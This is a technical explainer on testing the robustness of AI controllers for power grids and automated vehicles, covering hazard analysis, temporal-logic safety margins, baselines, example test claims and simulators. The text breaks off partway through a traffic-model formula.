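# Testing the robustness of AI controllers for power grids and autonomous transport before deployment

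## What these controllers do and how they can fail

Power grids and vehicles need continuous control, which means repeatedly measuring the state of the system, choosing an action, and measuring again once the action has taken effect. Human operators and drivers have long done much of this work, while conventional automation has handled the fastest parts. An AI controller is software that takes over some of these choices, often using a rule learned from data or simulated practice. Its failures can cause blackouts on a grid or collisions on a road. Testing its robustness before deployment means checking whether its performance stays within stated limits when conditions differ from those its designers had in mind.

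### The grid loop

A transmission grid is a network of high-voltage lines that meet at substations. Power divides over all the available paths according to physical laws, so operators cannot send it from a chosen power station to a chosen town. When a line drops out, its power moves at once to the remaining lines. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025) write in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* that a control room must always keep every line within its thermal limit, hold voltage in a safe range, and balance generation against consumption.

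Lines have a thermal limit because current heats them. Too much heat makes a line sag towards the ground or damages equipment, so protection devices or operators disconnect overloaded lines. Engineers track line loading, which is the flow divided by the limit. They also apply the N-1 rule, under which the grid must stay secure after losing any single component. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts (MW), together carry 240 MW into a city. Each line is loaded to 80% of its limit, but if one trips, the other two have to carry 120 MW each and both overload. Under N-1, the three lines together can therefore carry only 200 MW.

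Voltage varies from place to place on a grid. It drops at the end of a heavily loaded line and rises where solar panels feed power back. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) gives 0.95 to 1.05 times the nominal value as an example of a permitted range. Frequency is the same throughout an interconnected grid because the generators turn in step. It is normally 60 hertz (Hz) in North America and 50 Hz in Europe, but when consumption exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls.

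Researchers have given AI three main jobs on power grids, which differ most in how long the controller has to act. One is congestion management, or relieving overloaded lines, which runs in steps of about five minutes. At each step the controller receives the grid's layout, the flow on every line, and generation and consumption at the substations. It can then switch a line in or out, split a substation so that its lines no longer all connect to one another, change the output of generators, or use storage. Much of the research concentrates on switching because it costs almost nothing, unlike changing generators' output.

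Controlling a grid is difficult because there are so many possible actions. Van der Sar and colleagues put the number at roughly 65,000 for the 36-substation test grid in a 2020 competition run by RTE, the French transmission operator. Most entrants in the competition series combined a learned component with hand-written rules that do nothing while loading stays below a threshold, reconnect any line that has dropped out, and simulate a few candidate actions to choose the best. The second- and third-place entries in 2022 used no learned policy. An "AI controller" submitted for testing is therefore often a combination of parts, and a badly chosen threshold can make it fail as easily as a bad neural network can.

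Success at this job also leaves parts of grid operation untested. In those competitions the simulator, Grid2Op, handled voltage and the balance between generation and consumption, and its basic rules did not require N-1 security. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) do score plans by the worst loading after any single loss, but they warn that a loading below 100% does not by itself show that voltage margins, dynamic stability and protection settings are adequate.

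Voltage control works over minutes to hours, mostly on the lower-voltage distribution grid. The controller moves transformer taps, which change the ratio between two voltage levels, and sets how much reactive power inverters and other devices supply. Reactive power does no net work but raises or lowers local voltage. Jin notes that information about distribution grids is limited, so the controller acts under more uncertainty than one on the transmission grid.

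Fast frequency control leaves the least time. After a sudden loss of generation, and before any control responds, frequency falls at a rate of

(share of generation lost × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × H)

where H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply their full rated output. With 5% lost, 60 Hz and H at 4 seconds, the rate is 0.375 Hz per second. Frequency then leaves Jin's example band of 59.8 to 60.2 Hz in about half a second. Most wind and solar plants add little inertia, and with H at 2 seconds the time halves. A dispatcher can reject a proposal to split a substation, but nobody can review an action on this time scale. A frequency controller has to be right unsupervised, or have an automatic fallback behind it.

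### The vehicle loop

An automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task within its operating domain, the roads, weather and other conditions it is approved for. It typically repeats the following loop ten or more times a second. Perception software turns raw readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software then generates several possible paths for each nearby road user over the next few seconds. The planner uses these to pick a path and speed for the vehicle, and a low-level controller converts the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. The vehicle moves, other people react, and the sensors take new readings. Some developers train one neural network to cover most of this chain, which leaves a tester fewer intermediate results to inspect.

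Mistakes pass down the chain. If the perception software labels a waiting cyclist as a parked bicycle, the prediction software assigns no movement to it, the planner maintains the car's speed, and the brakes stay off even though they work properly. At 50 kilometres an hour a car covers about 14 metres each second, so if a correction comes half a second late, the car travels about 7 metres further.

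Other transport systems run similar control loops under tighter constraints. Driverless metros control speed and stopping on a closed track, while a separate signalling system enforces safe distances between trains. Aircraft collision avoidance systems track nearby aircraft and give pilots instructions to climb or descend. The newest family, ACAS X, selects these instructions from tables that its designers computed in advance using a probabilistic model of encounters. Adaptive traffic signals adjust the length of green lights to measured queues. A learned policy can choose those lengths, while separate hardware prevents conflicting green lights.

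### Learned policies and errors that grow

A policy is the learned rule by which a controller maps what it observes to an action. Vehicle developers often train policies to imitate human driving. Grid researchers rely more on reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to collect as much reward as possible. In the standard formulation, training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

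r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Since designers write the reward, a policy can score well while doing something that none of them wanted. Discounting also shrinks distant consequences. With γ at 0.99 and five-minute steps, a collapse one day ahead weighs less than 6% as much as the same collapse now.

The next difficulty comes from feedback. In a closed-loop test, the controller's actions change what it observes next, as they do in real operation, whereas an open-loop test gives it recorded observations that its actions can't affect.

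A faulty steering policy can look tolerable when tested on recorded driving and still steer a car out of its lane. If a car is 5 centimetres off the centre of its lane, a sound policy reduces the offset by a fifth at each step, while a faulty one increases it by a fifth. On a recording in which a human driver holds the car at 5 centimetres, the sound policy would always bring the next offset to 4 centimetres and the faulty one to 6, so the error is 2 centimetres on every frame. When the faulty policy drives the car itself, the offset grows to 6 centimetres, then 7.2, and reaches 31 after ten steps and 92 after sixteen. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on either side, so at ten steps a second it has left its lane in 1.6 seconds. The sound policy would have cut the offset to under 2 millimetres by then.

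Real cases can be worse than this arithmetic suggests, because a drifting car soon meets views that were rare in its training data, which raises its error per step. On the grid, a bad switching action changes every later power flow. It can also be impossible to correct right away, because Grid2Op imitates real equipment by imposing a waiting time before the same line or substation can be switched again.

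### Robustness, resilience, average performance and safety

People often use "average performance" and "safety" interchangeably, and can easily mistake a test of one for a test of the other. Average performance is the mean score over many runs. A controller can raise it while failing disastrously in a few runs, because enough good runs will outweigh one blackout. Safety concerns the unacceptable outcomes. Jin shows how reinforcement learning can express this difference mathematically. A designer can add a cost for violations and require only that its expected total stay under a threshold, which allows occasional violations and may suit battery wear. A stricter version requires the total to stay under the threshold in practically every run.

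A controller is robust if it keeps its performance within stated limits under a stated set of disturbances. A claim of robustness cannot be tested unless it specifies both the limits and the disturbances. Robustness is also different from safety. For example, a vehicle that pulls over whenever spray blurs its cameras is not robust to heavy rain, but it may well be safe.

Resilience is the ability to recover after performance drops, and testers measure it by how far performance falls and how long recovery takes. Both measures matter because a smaller disruption can take longer to recover from. In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) tampered with the measurements reaching a trained congestion controller on a small simulated grid, then compared the grid's state with its undisturbed course. In one plotted run, the state deviated sharply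 and returned in about 20 steps, or 100 minutes. A later, smaller deviation took about 200 steps, or nearly 17 hours.

### Five kinds of disturbance

| Kind | On the grid | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Natural variation | Cloud cover cuts solar output faster than forecast | Low sun, rain, a hesitant driver ahead |
| Component failure | A line or generator trips | A tyre bursts or a brake actuator weakens |
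| Faulty data | A meter sends zero, or an old value | A dirty lens hides part of the view |
| Deliberate attack | An intruder alters flow readings | Someone places stickers on a sign to mislead the cameras |
| Conditions outside the operating domain | A grid layout for which the controller has no approval | Snow, for a service approved only for dry roads |

Unlike component failure, faulty data changes only the controller's information about the physical system, so the controller may try to fix a grid that is working properly. The same faulty reading can come from an accident or an attack, and the difference matters for testing. Tjhay and colleagues imitate failing instruments by dropping or distorting randomly chosen values, for half an hour on average, whereas their most capable attacker learns which moment and which alteration will do the most damage. Testers can estimate how often meters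 fail, but attacks have no such stable rate because attackers adapt to whatever they find. When the controller is outside its operating domain, it should recognise this and hand over to its fallback.

Some problems fall into more than one category. A storm, for example, can knock out a power line and its meter together. Other controllers can also be a disturbance. In thousands of grid simulations by RAND, a US research institute, overall performance began to decline once a critical mass of operators used AI, because operators without it struggled to respond to unexpected moves. A test with a single AI controller on an otherwise conventional grid would miss that effect.

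### Where such controllers are in use

On transmission grids, AI still mostly recommends actions, and people carry them out. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis done at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, reports that the first AI-based tools have reached control rooms but "remain in the assistance mode". The example is GridOptions, which proposes switching plans. "AI" is a loose label for it, since Groeneveld and colleagues describe it as dynamic programming combined with engineers' heuristics, a search method rather than RL.

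Outside the Netherlands, too, these tools mainly advise human operators. NESO, the system operator for Great Britain, found 13 transmission operators in Europe, Asia and the United States using partly developed tools for optimising grid layout. In most cases, a support team runs the simulations and advises the control room. NESO estimated that full automation would cost £50–100 million over several years. The German research project *InnOpTEM*, which includes RL among its methods, also describes its approaches as mainly decision support for now.

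*A-CPES* (2026) finds that agentic AI, meaning systems that start and carry out whole sequences of work, remains rare in energy, and that the few prototypes control a simulator rather than a real system. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, October 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. China may have gone further. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a platform launched in July handles forecasting, dispatch and trading for a 10-gigawatt hydro, wind and solar base in Sichuan. But the benefit a company official described was that a planning job now takes about ten minutes instead of one to two hours, and the platform may handle dispatch without issuing orders unattended.

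Unattended control is easier to find at the edges of the grid. RAND describes AI systems that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, where a single mistake causes discomfort or wastes money before it threatens the network.

On the roads, by contrast, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. It served 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Regulator's data show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half the miles carry no passenger,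 so ride counts understate the driving. Service on this scale has also brought software recalls.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), however, reports that after more than fifty years of research, no system in operation automates the decisions of air traffic controllers, so the divide is not strictly between grids and transport.

A driverless fleet accumulates closed-loop evidence with every mile, so testers can use its operating record to judge how the software performs on its own. A grid tool's record reflects both the software and the dispatcher, who in the workflow that Tjhay and colleagues describe may accept a recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another action. Because dispatchers can turn down bad proposals before they affect the grid, years of good results give little support to letting the same software act alone.

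## Stating what the controller must withstand

Naming limits and disturbances is the first step in making "the controller is robust" a claim that a test can refute. The full claim has five parts. The operating domain fixes where and when the controller may run. The set of disturbances lists what will go wrong during the tests, how badly and how often. The requirement describes what must stay true throughout a single run, such as no line exceeding its thermal limit. The threshold sets how many runs may break the requirement, and the confidence level sets how strong the evidence must be. At a 95% level, a controller whose true failure rate exceeds the threshold should pass at most one time in twenty.

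The threshold also determines what evidence refutes the claim. If the claim is that no single line loss will ever cause a blackout, one valid counterexample refutes it, but passed runs can't prove it unless they cover every case. If the claim allows one failure in a thousand runs, a single blackout is weak evidence against it, and the tester has to estimate the failure rate from many runs. The tester also needs a rule for choosing those runs, because a controller that fails in 5% of the worst scenarios a search can find may fail on a much smaller share of ordinary days.

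### Drawing the operating domain

A vehicle's operating domain has to specify roads, weather, speeds and lighting. A grid controller's has to specify the network layouts, the range of demand and the planned outages it may face. If the domain is vague or the tests ignore it, the results can overstate or understate the controller's robustness.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "false rejection" for failing a vehicle in a situation it could not have handled. It cites a manual review of 192 crashes from AV-Fuzzer, a program that generates test scenarios, in which other simulated road users were found to be at fault in 151 cases. The opposite error, false acceptance, can occur when a test car meets a green light at a distance and speed that let it pass without slowing, because the result looks the same whether its software obeys traffic lights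 or ignores them.

Li and colleagues test under what they call nominal conditions: a vehicle with no defects, clear road markings, no roadworks, and other road users who obey the law. That is a legitimate domain, but passing tests within it gives no evidence about how the controller handles burst tyres or drivers who run red lights. Those have to appear in the claim as disturbances.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that an autonomous vehicle is, by default, responsible for keeping itself from operating outside its domain. A claim about how the controller performs in clear weather therefore needs to be paired with one about what happens when fog arrives halfway through a journey.

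### Finding the hazards

Safety engineers work backwards from harm, because testers who list only the disturbances they think of will leave gaps. Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) under ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. They combine each malfunction with the driving situations in which it could occur, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and whether the people involved could still control the hazard. Many hazards are harder to control in a driverless vehicle because nobody is at the wheel to brake.

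*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chandra Shekar and Arab, 2025) turns such hazards into simulated scenarios with numerical ranges. In its pedestrian and cyclist crossings, the car travels at 20 to 50 kilometres an hour and the other person at 0.5 to 2.5 metres a second, approaching at an angle of 30 to 100 degrees. The two start 10 to 50 metres apart. Ranges like these can go into a claim once the tester has checked them against physics. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 50 kilometres an hour needs 12 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. It cannot stop for someone standing 10 metres ahead, and if it also has no room to steer around them, the test will wrongly reject any controller.

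Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), as used under ISO 26262, starts from malfunctions, but a controller can cause an accident while every component works. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) includes these cases, as *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) explains. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that can lead to them, called hazards. They then draw the control loop, showing the controller's actions and the feedback it receives. For each action, they ask when it would be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might do any of these things.

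Applied to a grid controller that splits a substation to relieve an overloaded line, these questions might produce the following list.

| How the action goes wrong | Hazard | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Taken while a parallel line is out for maintenance | The remaining line overloads | Repeat the congested hours with each planned outage |
| Omitted as loading climbs | Protection disconnects the line | Raise demand faster than forecast |
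| Taken too late | Other lines have already tripped | Delay the flow readings |
| Steps in the wrong order | Customers lose supply between two switching steps | Check the grid after every step |
| Kept up after congestion clears | The next line loss causes an overload | Trip a line during a quiet hour |

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes each unsafe action in five parts: the controller, the action, the way it goes wrong, the context, and the hazard. Testers get most of their disturbances from the context. For example, splitting a substation may be dangerous only during one particular maintenance outage.

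*Towards a Systematic Approach for Smart Grid Hazard Analysis and Experiment Specification* (Smith, Piatkowska and colleagues, 2023) followed this path from loss to test on a low-voltage network where solar inverters adjust their reactive power to hold the voltage steady. One loss was grid instability, and one hazard leading to it was oscillating voltage. The voltage could oscillate if a delayed measurement caused an inverter to receive the right setting too late. The delay might come from a low-cost wireless network or from someone jamming it.

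The analysis could not determine how severe the oscillations would be, so the paper specifies an experiment to measure this. The experiment starts with the voltage within 10% of 230 volts and no delay in the measurements. The tester then delays the measurements reaching one or more buildings, for example by 100 milliseconds or a second, changes the local load so that the controller has to respond, and records the voltage at every load. This measures severity, so a tester who wanted a pass or fail result would have to add a limit, such as no more than ten seconds outside the 10% band.

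STPA takes a lot of expert labour, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) acknowledges. It is also harder to apply to learned policies, because it requires engineers to identify the controller's internal model of the grid or road, which they can seldom read off a neural network. They can still list the dangerous actions just as well, but they have to test the policy to find out when it takes them.

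ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm that occurs although nothing has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* divides the weaknesses behind this harm into incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A weakness causes harm only when a triggering condition exposes it. For example, a camera that performs poorly in glare may cause no harm until a pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun.

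The standard sorts scenarios into four groups by whether engineers are aware of them (known or unknown) and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour (unsafe or safe). The crossing in low sun starts out unknown and unsafe, then becomes known and unsafe once a test exposes the failure. Engineers can reclassify it as known and safe after they have changed the system and shown that the remaining risk is acceptable. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates the discovery of unsafe scenarios by flagging every simulated layout in which the navigation software breaks a safety limit.

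Progress is hard to judge from these reclassifications. Finding fifty new unsafe scenarios removes fifty from the unknown set, but may also mean the set was larger than anyone thought. ISO 21448 therefore requires different evidence for each group. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), engineers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard covers only road vehicles, but grid testers can sort scenarios the same way. The single-component losses on an N-1 list are known, while a storm that takes out a line and its meter together may stay unknown until someone simulates it.

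### Measuring the margin

It helps to know by how much each run meets or breaks a requirement. Signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on measurements that change over time, gives every run a signed margin that measures this. A positive margin means the run meets the requirement, a negative margin means the run breaks it, and a margin of exactly zero could mean either.

Suppose three lines are at 82%, 91% and 97% of a limit of 100%. They have 18, 9 and 3 points to spare. All three must stay under the limit, so the margin is the smallest of these numbers, 3 points. The same rule applies over time:

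margin = the minimum, over all lines and all moments, of (100 − loading)

*Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) gives rules for calculating the margin of a more complicated requirement from the margins of its parts. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign.

A vehicle might be required to stay at least 1 metre from a pedestrian whenever it is moving. The margin is the smallest gap minus that 1 metre. If the gap shrinks from 6 metres to 3, then to 1.4, and opens again to 2.2, the margin is 0.4 metres. If the gap had shrunk to 0.7 metres, the margin would be −0.3 metres and the car would have failed the requirement, even if it touched nobody. The readings have to be close together because the gap may briefly be smaller than any reading shows. At 40 kilometres an hour, a car covers 1.1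 metres between readings taken ten times a second.

Slow readings are a bigger problem on the grid, where many requirements allow a short overload. *Safeguarding Learning-based Control for Smart Energy Systems with Sampling Specifications* (Cheng, Venkataramanan and colleagues, 2023) studies an RL controller that reads the lines every 5 minutes, under a rule that no line may stay overloaded for more than 10. If two readings in a row show an overload, it may have lasted barely 5 minutes or almost 15, so the readings can't show whether the rule was broken. The paper therefore checks a stricter rule, under which an overload at one reading must be gone by the next. Any run that meets the stricter rule also meets the original. In the simulated grid, the probability of meeting the stricter rule was 0.8912, so the 10-minute rule holds at least that often. The paper sets no pass threshold, but few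 control rooms would accept a controller that might break the rule in one run out of nine.

The choice of requirement can change the sign of the margin. Suppose a line has successive readings of 94%, 103%, 97% and 92%. If the requirement forbids any overload, the margin is −3 points. If an overload only has to be gone by the next reading, the tester takes the better reading from each neighbouring pair. Those readings have 6, 3 and 8 points to spare, and the margin is the smallest of these, +3 points.

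A margin is measured on a single run. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) prove that any other run that differs from it by less than the margin throughout also meets the requirement. If a run passes with 3 points to spare, recording errors of less than 3 points cannot have turned a failure into a pass. The controller may still fail if its inputs are off by 3 points, because one slightly different reading could make it switch another line and change everything after that. To find out, a tester has to corrupt the inputs and run the controller again.

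The requirement can also be too narrow. The three lines carrying 240 megawatts into a city have a margin of 20 points while all are in service, but they fail the N-1 rule. A controller can also achieve an excellent margin without doing its job, for example by disconnecting a city to relieve the lines that feed it, or by keeping a car parked so that it never hits a pedestrian. Claims therefore also need a requirement for the service itself, such as keeping customers supplied or completing the journey.

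### What an average hides

The total reward, which RL developers already have for each run, is a poor substitute because spare capacity on some lines can offset an overload on another. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a set of grid-control tasks, adds together a reward for keeping the grid running, a reward for spare capacity summed over the lines, and a penalty for costs. Its smallest grid has 20 lines. Suppose that all the lines have equal limits, and that one controller leaves 19 of them at 50% and one at 110%, which is 10 points over its limit. The average spare capacity is 47 points. A second controller holds every line at 60%, for an average of 40 points. The spare-capacity reward is higher for the first controller, even though it overloads a line and the second doesn't.

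Averaging over runs hides even more. Marchesini and colleagues report survival, the share of a simulated month for which the grid keeps operating. Their best average on the smallest grid is 0.99, which could mean that the grid survives 99 months out of 100 and collapses at the start of the other, or that every month ends in a blackout about seven hours early.

RL2Grid also has versions with explicit safety constraints, which either forbid unmet demand and splitting the grid into separate islands or cap the total number of overloads. Marchesini and colleagues trained a learning method under these constraints. It performed poorly even on the smallest grid, and its overloads were worse than those of methods trained without the constraints. The researchers suspect that the constraints made learning harder. Including a constraint in the training objective does not show that the finished policy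 satisfies it, so the tester has to measure violations separately.

### Choosing the baseline and the threshold

A failure rate is more informative when compared with a baseline, which is the performance of some alternative on the same runs. However, every baseline makes some requirement easy to meet.

Doing nothing is the weakest baseline. The grid survives a quiet day without help, so almost any cautious controller will pass a test made up mostly of quiet days. On bad days, a controller can do much better than inaction and still be useless. Marchesini and colleagues report a best average survival of 0.29 on a 36-substation grid, or about nine days of a month.

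An expert rule is harder to beat, and comparisons with it often go wrong because the controller being tested contains the rule. RL2Grid includes the common rule of doing nothing while loading is below a threshold, which it sets at 95%. Adding this rule raised the average survival of one learning method on the smallest grid from 0.07 to 0.86. A developer who compared the method with and without the rule could credit learning with an improvement that came from the rule. The tester should therefore also run the rule without a learned policy.

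An optimiser uses a model of the system to search for the best action. A controller can come close to its performance much more easily if the optimiser had little time or a crude model. For switching on large grids, Marchesini and colleagues note that nobody has a practical way to compute the best layout, so the "optimal" baseline may just be the best item on a shortlist. If the baseline uses the same simulator as the controller, it will also share any mistakes in that simulator.

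Human operators are the natural comparison for software meant to take over their work, but they are easy to beat on a score that leaves out part of their job. An operator who keeps spare capacity in case another line fails will look wasteful if the score counts only cost and existing overloads. Operators also perform worse than usual on unfamiliar screens or without their colleagues. In a fair trial, they have their usual tools and are scored on everything they are responsible for.

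For vehicles, the usual human baseline is a competent and careful driver, which is also a legal standard. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "careful" as noticing risk in time and "competent" as driving well in critical situations. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated driving on motorways, uses mathematical models of such a driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models identify the scenarios in which the driver could avoid a crash, and the automated driving system (ADS) must avoid a crash in those scenarios.

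The outcome then depends on how good the imaginary driver is, and a slow one makes it easier for poor software to pass. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car doing 50 kilometres an hour. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 24 metres. One who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 35. An ADS that hits the pedestrian fails if it is compared with the quicker driver, but if it is compared with the slower one, the crash counts as unpreventable and is excluded from the results.

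*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gets from a baseline to a threshold by following an example in ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking. The hazard is braking for no reason, which can cause a collision from behind. The example requires this to happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Dividing the distance that all vehicles travel in a year by the number of such collisions gives the average distance between them. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, the average is 2 million kilometres. Engineers can multiply this distance by a safety factor before working out how much test driving would demonstrate it.

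Betschinske and colleagues point out that this threshold is too strict in one respect, because most needless braking causes no collision. It is too lenient in another, because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision, so the system does less good than the comparison assumes. They read the example as applying a "positive risk balance", under which the system must prevent more harm than it causes. ISO 21448 also allows other principles, including being at least as safe as a comparable existing system, or reducing risk as far as is reasonable. The first of these is easy to meet if the existing system is mediocre, and the second leaves room to argue that a fix costs too much. The claim should therefore state which principle was used to set its number.

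### Two complete claims

With figures chosen for illustration, a claim for a grid controller might read:

> The controller may switch lines and split substations without human approval on the 36-substation test grid. Demand is between 40% and 95% of the recorded peak, and at most one line is out for maintenance. Testers draw each day at random from three years of demand and weather data. Each day they trip one line or generator at a random moment, excluding any whose loss would cut off customers whatever the controller did. They also blank up to two flow readings for up to 30 minutes. Throughout the day, every customer must keep their supply, the grid must stay in one piece, and any line that reaches its limit must be below it by the next five-minute reading. The tests must show with 95% confidence that the controller breaks this requirement on fewer than 1 day in 1,000. The controller must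 also break it on no more of the tested days than the 95% rule does running alone.

A claim for an ADS might read:

> The ADS may drive without a human driver in daylight on dry city streets with speed limits of up to 50 kilometres an hour. In each run, a pedestrian enters its path 10 to 50 metres ahead, moving at 0.5 to 2.5 metres a second, while dirt hides up to a tenth of one camera's view. Testers draw speeds and distances in the proportions they have observed on those streets. They leave out runs in which a driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared could not stop at least 1 metre short. In the remaining runs, the vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian whenever it is moving, failing in fewer than 1 run in 10,000. On the same streets with nothing in its path, it must brake hard less than once in 2 million kilometres, the average distance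 between rear-end collisions there. Testers must show both rates with 95% confidence.

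## Building a simulator and checking it against reality

Testers can't rely mainly on field tests for grid and driving controllers, because that would mean tripping lines on a live grid or sending pedestrians in front of moving cars thousands of times. They have to do most of the runs in a simulator, a program that calculates how the physical system would respond to the controller's actions. Every simulator leaves something out to run fast enough. Before a simulated pass can count as evidence, testers have to know what is missing and measure how far the simulator's predictions differ from reality.

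### Grid simulators

Grid engineers use three main types of simulation. More detail costs much more computing time.

| Simulation | What it calculates | Time step | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady-state power flow | Voltages and line flows once the grid has settled | None, because each solution is a snapshot | How the grid gets from one settled state to the next |
| Dynamic simulation | Generator speeds, frequency and voltage levels after a disturbance | A few milliseconds | Distortion within a single cycle, and usually differences between the three phases |
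| Electromagnetic-transient (EMT) simulation | The voltage and current waveforms in each phase | Often around 50 microseconds | Most of the surrounding grid, and anything slower than a few seconds or minutes |

A power-flow program solves for the voltages at which the power entering every substation equals the power leaving it. In a common simplification, the flow on a line is the difference in voltage angle between its ends divided by its reactance, a measure of how strongly it opposes alternating current. Two parallel lines have the same angle difference, so if one has twice the reactance of the other, it carries half as much power, and 300 MW splits into 200 and 100. When a controller switches a line, the program solves the equations again for the new layout. The new solution may appear safe even if the real grid would never reach it, for example because a generator would fall out of step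 with the rest of the grid in the first second after the switch.

Dynamic simulation covers that first second. It adds equations for how generators speed up and slow down and how their controls respond. To save time, it treats each voltage as a smooth wave and tracks only the wave's size and angle. That works well for large spinning machines, but solar plants, batteries and data centres connect through power electronics, which can react to a distorted wave within one cycle (17 milliseconds at 60 Hz).

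Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the waveforms of voltage and current. At 50 microseconds a step, five minutes of grid operation would take 6 million steps, so engineers save it for cases that need it. In slides on connecting large loads for the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid engineers, Thomas puts power-flow, short-circuit and dynamic studies first, then a screening step to determine whether EMT studies are necessary. Reasons to run them include a very large facility, a weak local grid, and a load that rises and falls in cycles, as the power demand of AI training does.

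The type of simulation limits what a test can show about a controller. A power flow simulation can show whether a switching plan relieves an overloaded line, but it can't test a fast frequency controller because it doesn't calculate frequency changes.

### Grid2Op and RL2Grid

Grid2Op, the simulator used in RTE's competitions, runs a long series of power flows. In RL2Grid, a full run covers a month in five-minute steps, or 8,640 steps for a 30-day month. Each step works as follows:

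1. The controller receives the latest grid measurements and any waiting times before it can switch equipment again.
2. It chooses an action, which may be to do nothing.
3. Grid2Op checks the action against its operating rules, such as the waiting times and the limits on how fast generators can change output. It replaces a forbidden action with doing nothing.
4. It applies the action, loads the next values of demand and generation, and takes out any line due for maintenance. On some grids an "opponent" also trips random lines without warning, to imitate events such as storms.
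5. It solves the power flow. If a line has now been over its limit for more than two steps, Grid2Op disconnects it and solves again, which may reveal new overloads.
6. The run ends if some demand goes unmet or part of the grid becomes isolated. Otherwise, the controller receives its reward and the next set of measurements.

Engineers from RTE, the German operator 50Hertz and the British system operator helped to build RL2Grid on top of this simulator. RL2Grid has 39 tasks on grids of 14 to 118 substations. In 32 tasks the controller switches lines and rearranges substations, and in the other seven it changes the output of generators and batteries. A substation with only seven elements has 55 possible rearrangements by the formula that Marchesini and colleagues use. They therefore used 72 hours of simulation to rank the switching actions by how long each kept the grid running, and gave the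 controller only the best ones at the easier levels. The easiest level on the smallest grid has 50 of the 209 actions. Since the ranking comes from the simulator, the shortlist can include actions that look good because of a simulator error.

Standard RL methods did poorly on these tasks. On the easiest switching level, without hand-written rules, the best method kept the 14-substation grid running for an average of 74% of the month. The best average on the 36-substation grid was 6%. Expert rules raised those averages to 99% and 29%, but even with them no method exceeded 28% on the 118-substation grids. Methods that changed generator output instead of switching never averaged more than 25% on any grid they were tried on. These were basic methods limited to 48 hours of computing, so their scores don't show what a specialised controller could achieve.

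The scores also show that a result from one simulated grid may not hold on another. Marchesini and colleagues compared the do-nothing rule for quiet periods with one that gradually restores the grid's original layout. Doing nothing gave better results on the smallest grid with all three learning methods, but restoring the layout was better with all three on each of the three larger grids in the comparison.

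Moving to a real grid is a bigger step. Marchesini and colleagues point out that real systems have hundreds or thousands of buses (the connection points inside substations), and that their own demand and generation data are realistic but synthetic. The simulated controller can connect every element to every bus, which real operators can't do. The random opponent is also a weak substitute for N-1 testing, because it doesn't test the loss of each component in turn.

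### Vehicle simulators

The main choices in a vehicle simulator are how the other road users behave and what the vehicle's sensors receive. The simplest approach, log replay, takes a recorded drive, replaces the recording vehicle with the test vehicle, and moves everyone else along their recorded paths. The other road users behave as real people did, but they react to the original vehicle rather than the test vehicle. If the recorded car was travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and the test vehicle has slowed to 30, a replayed car 12 metres behind, still travelling at 50, will hit it about two seconds later. Replay can also make a dangerous manoeuvre look safe, which is harder to notice. This happens if the test vehicle cuts in at a point where the recorded driver behind happened to brake.

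Reactive traffic avoids this by giving each simulated road user a rule for responding. One widely used rule, the intelligent driver model, sets the acceleration of a following car to

a × [1 − (v ÷ v₀)⁴ − (s* ÷ s)²]

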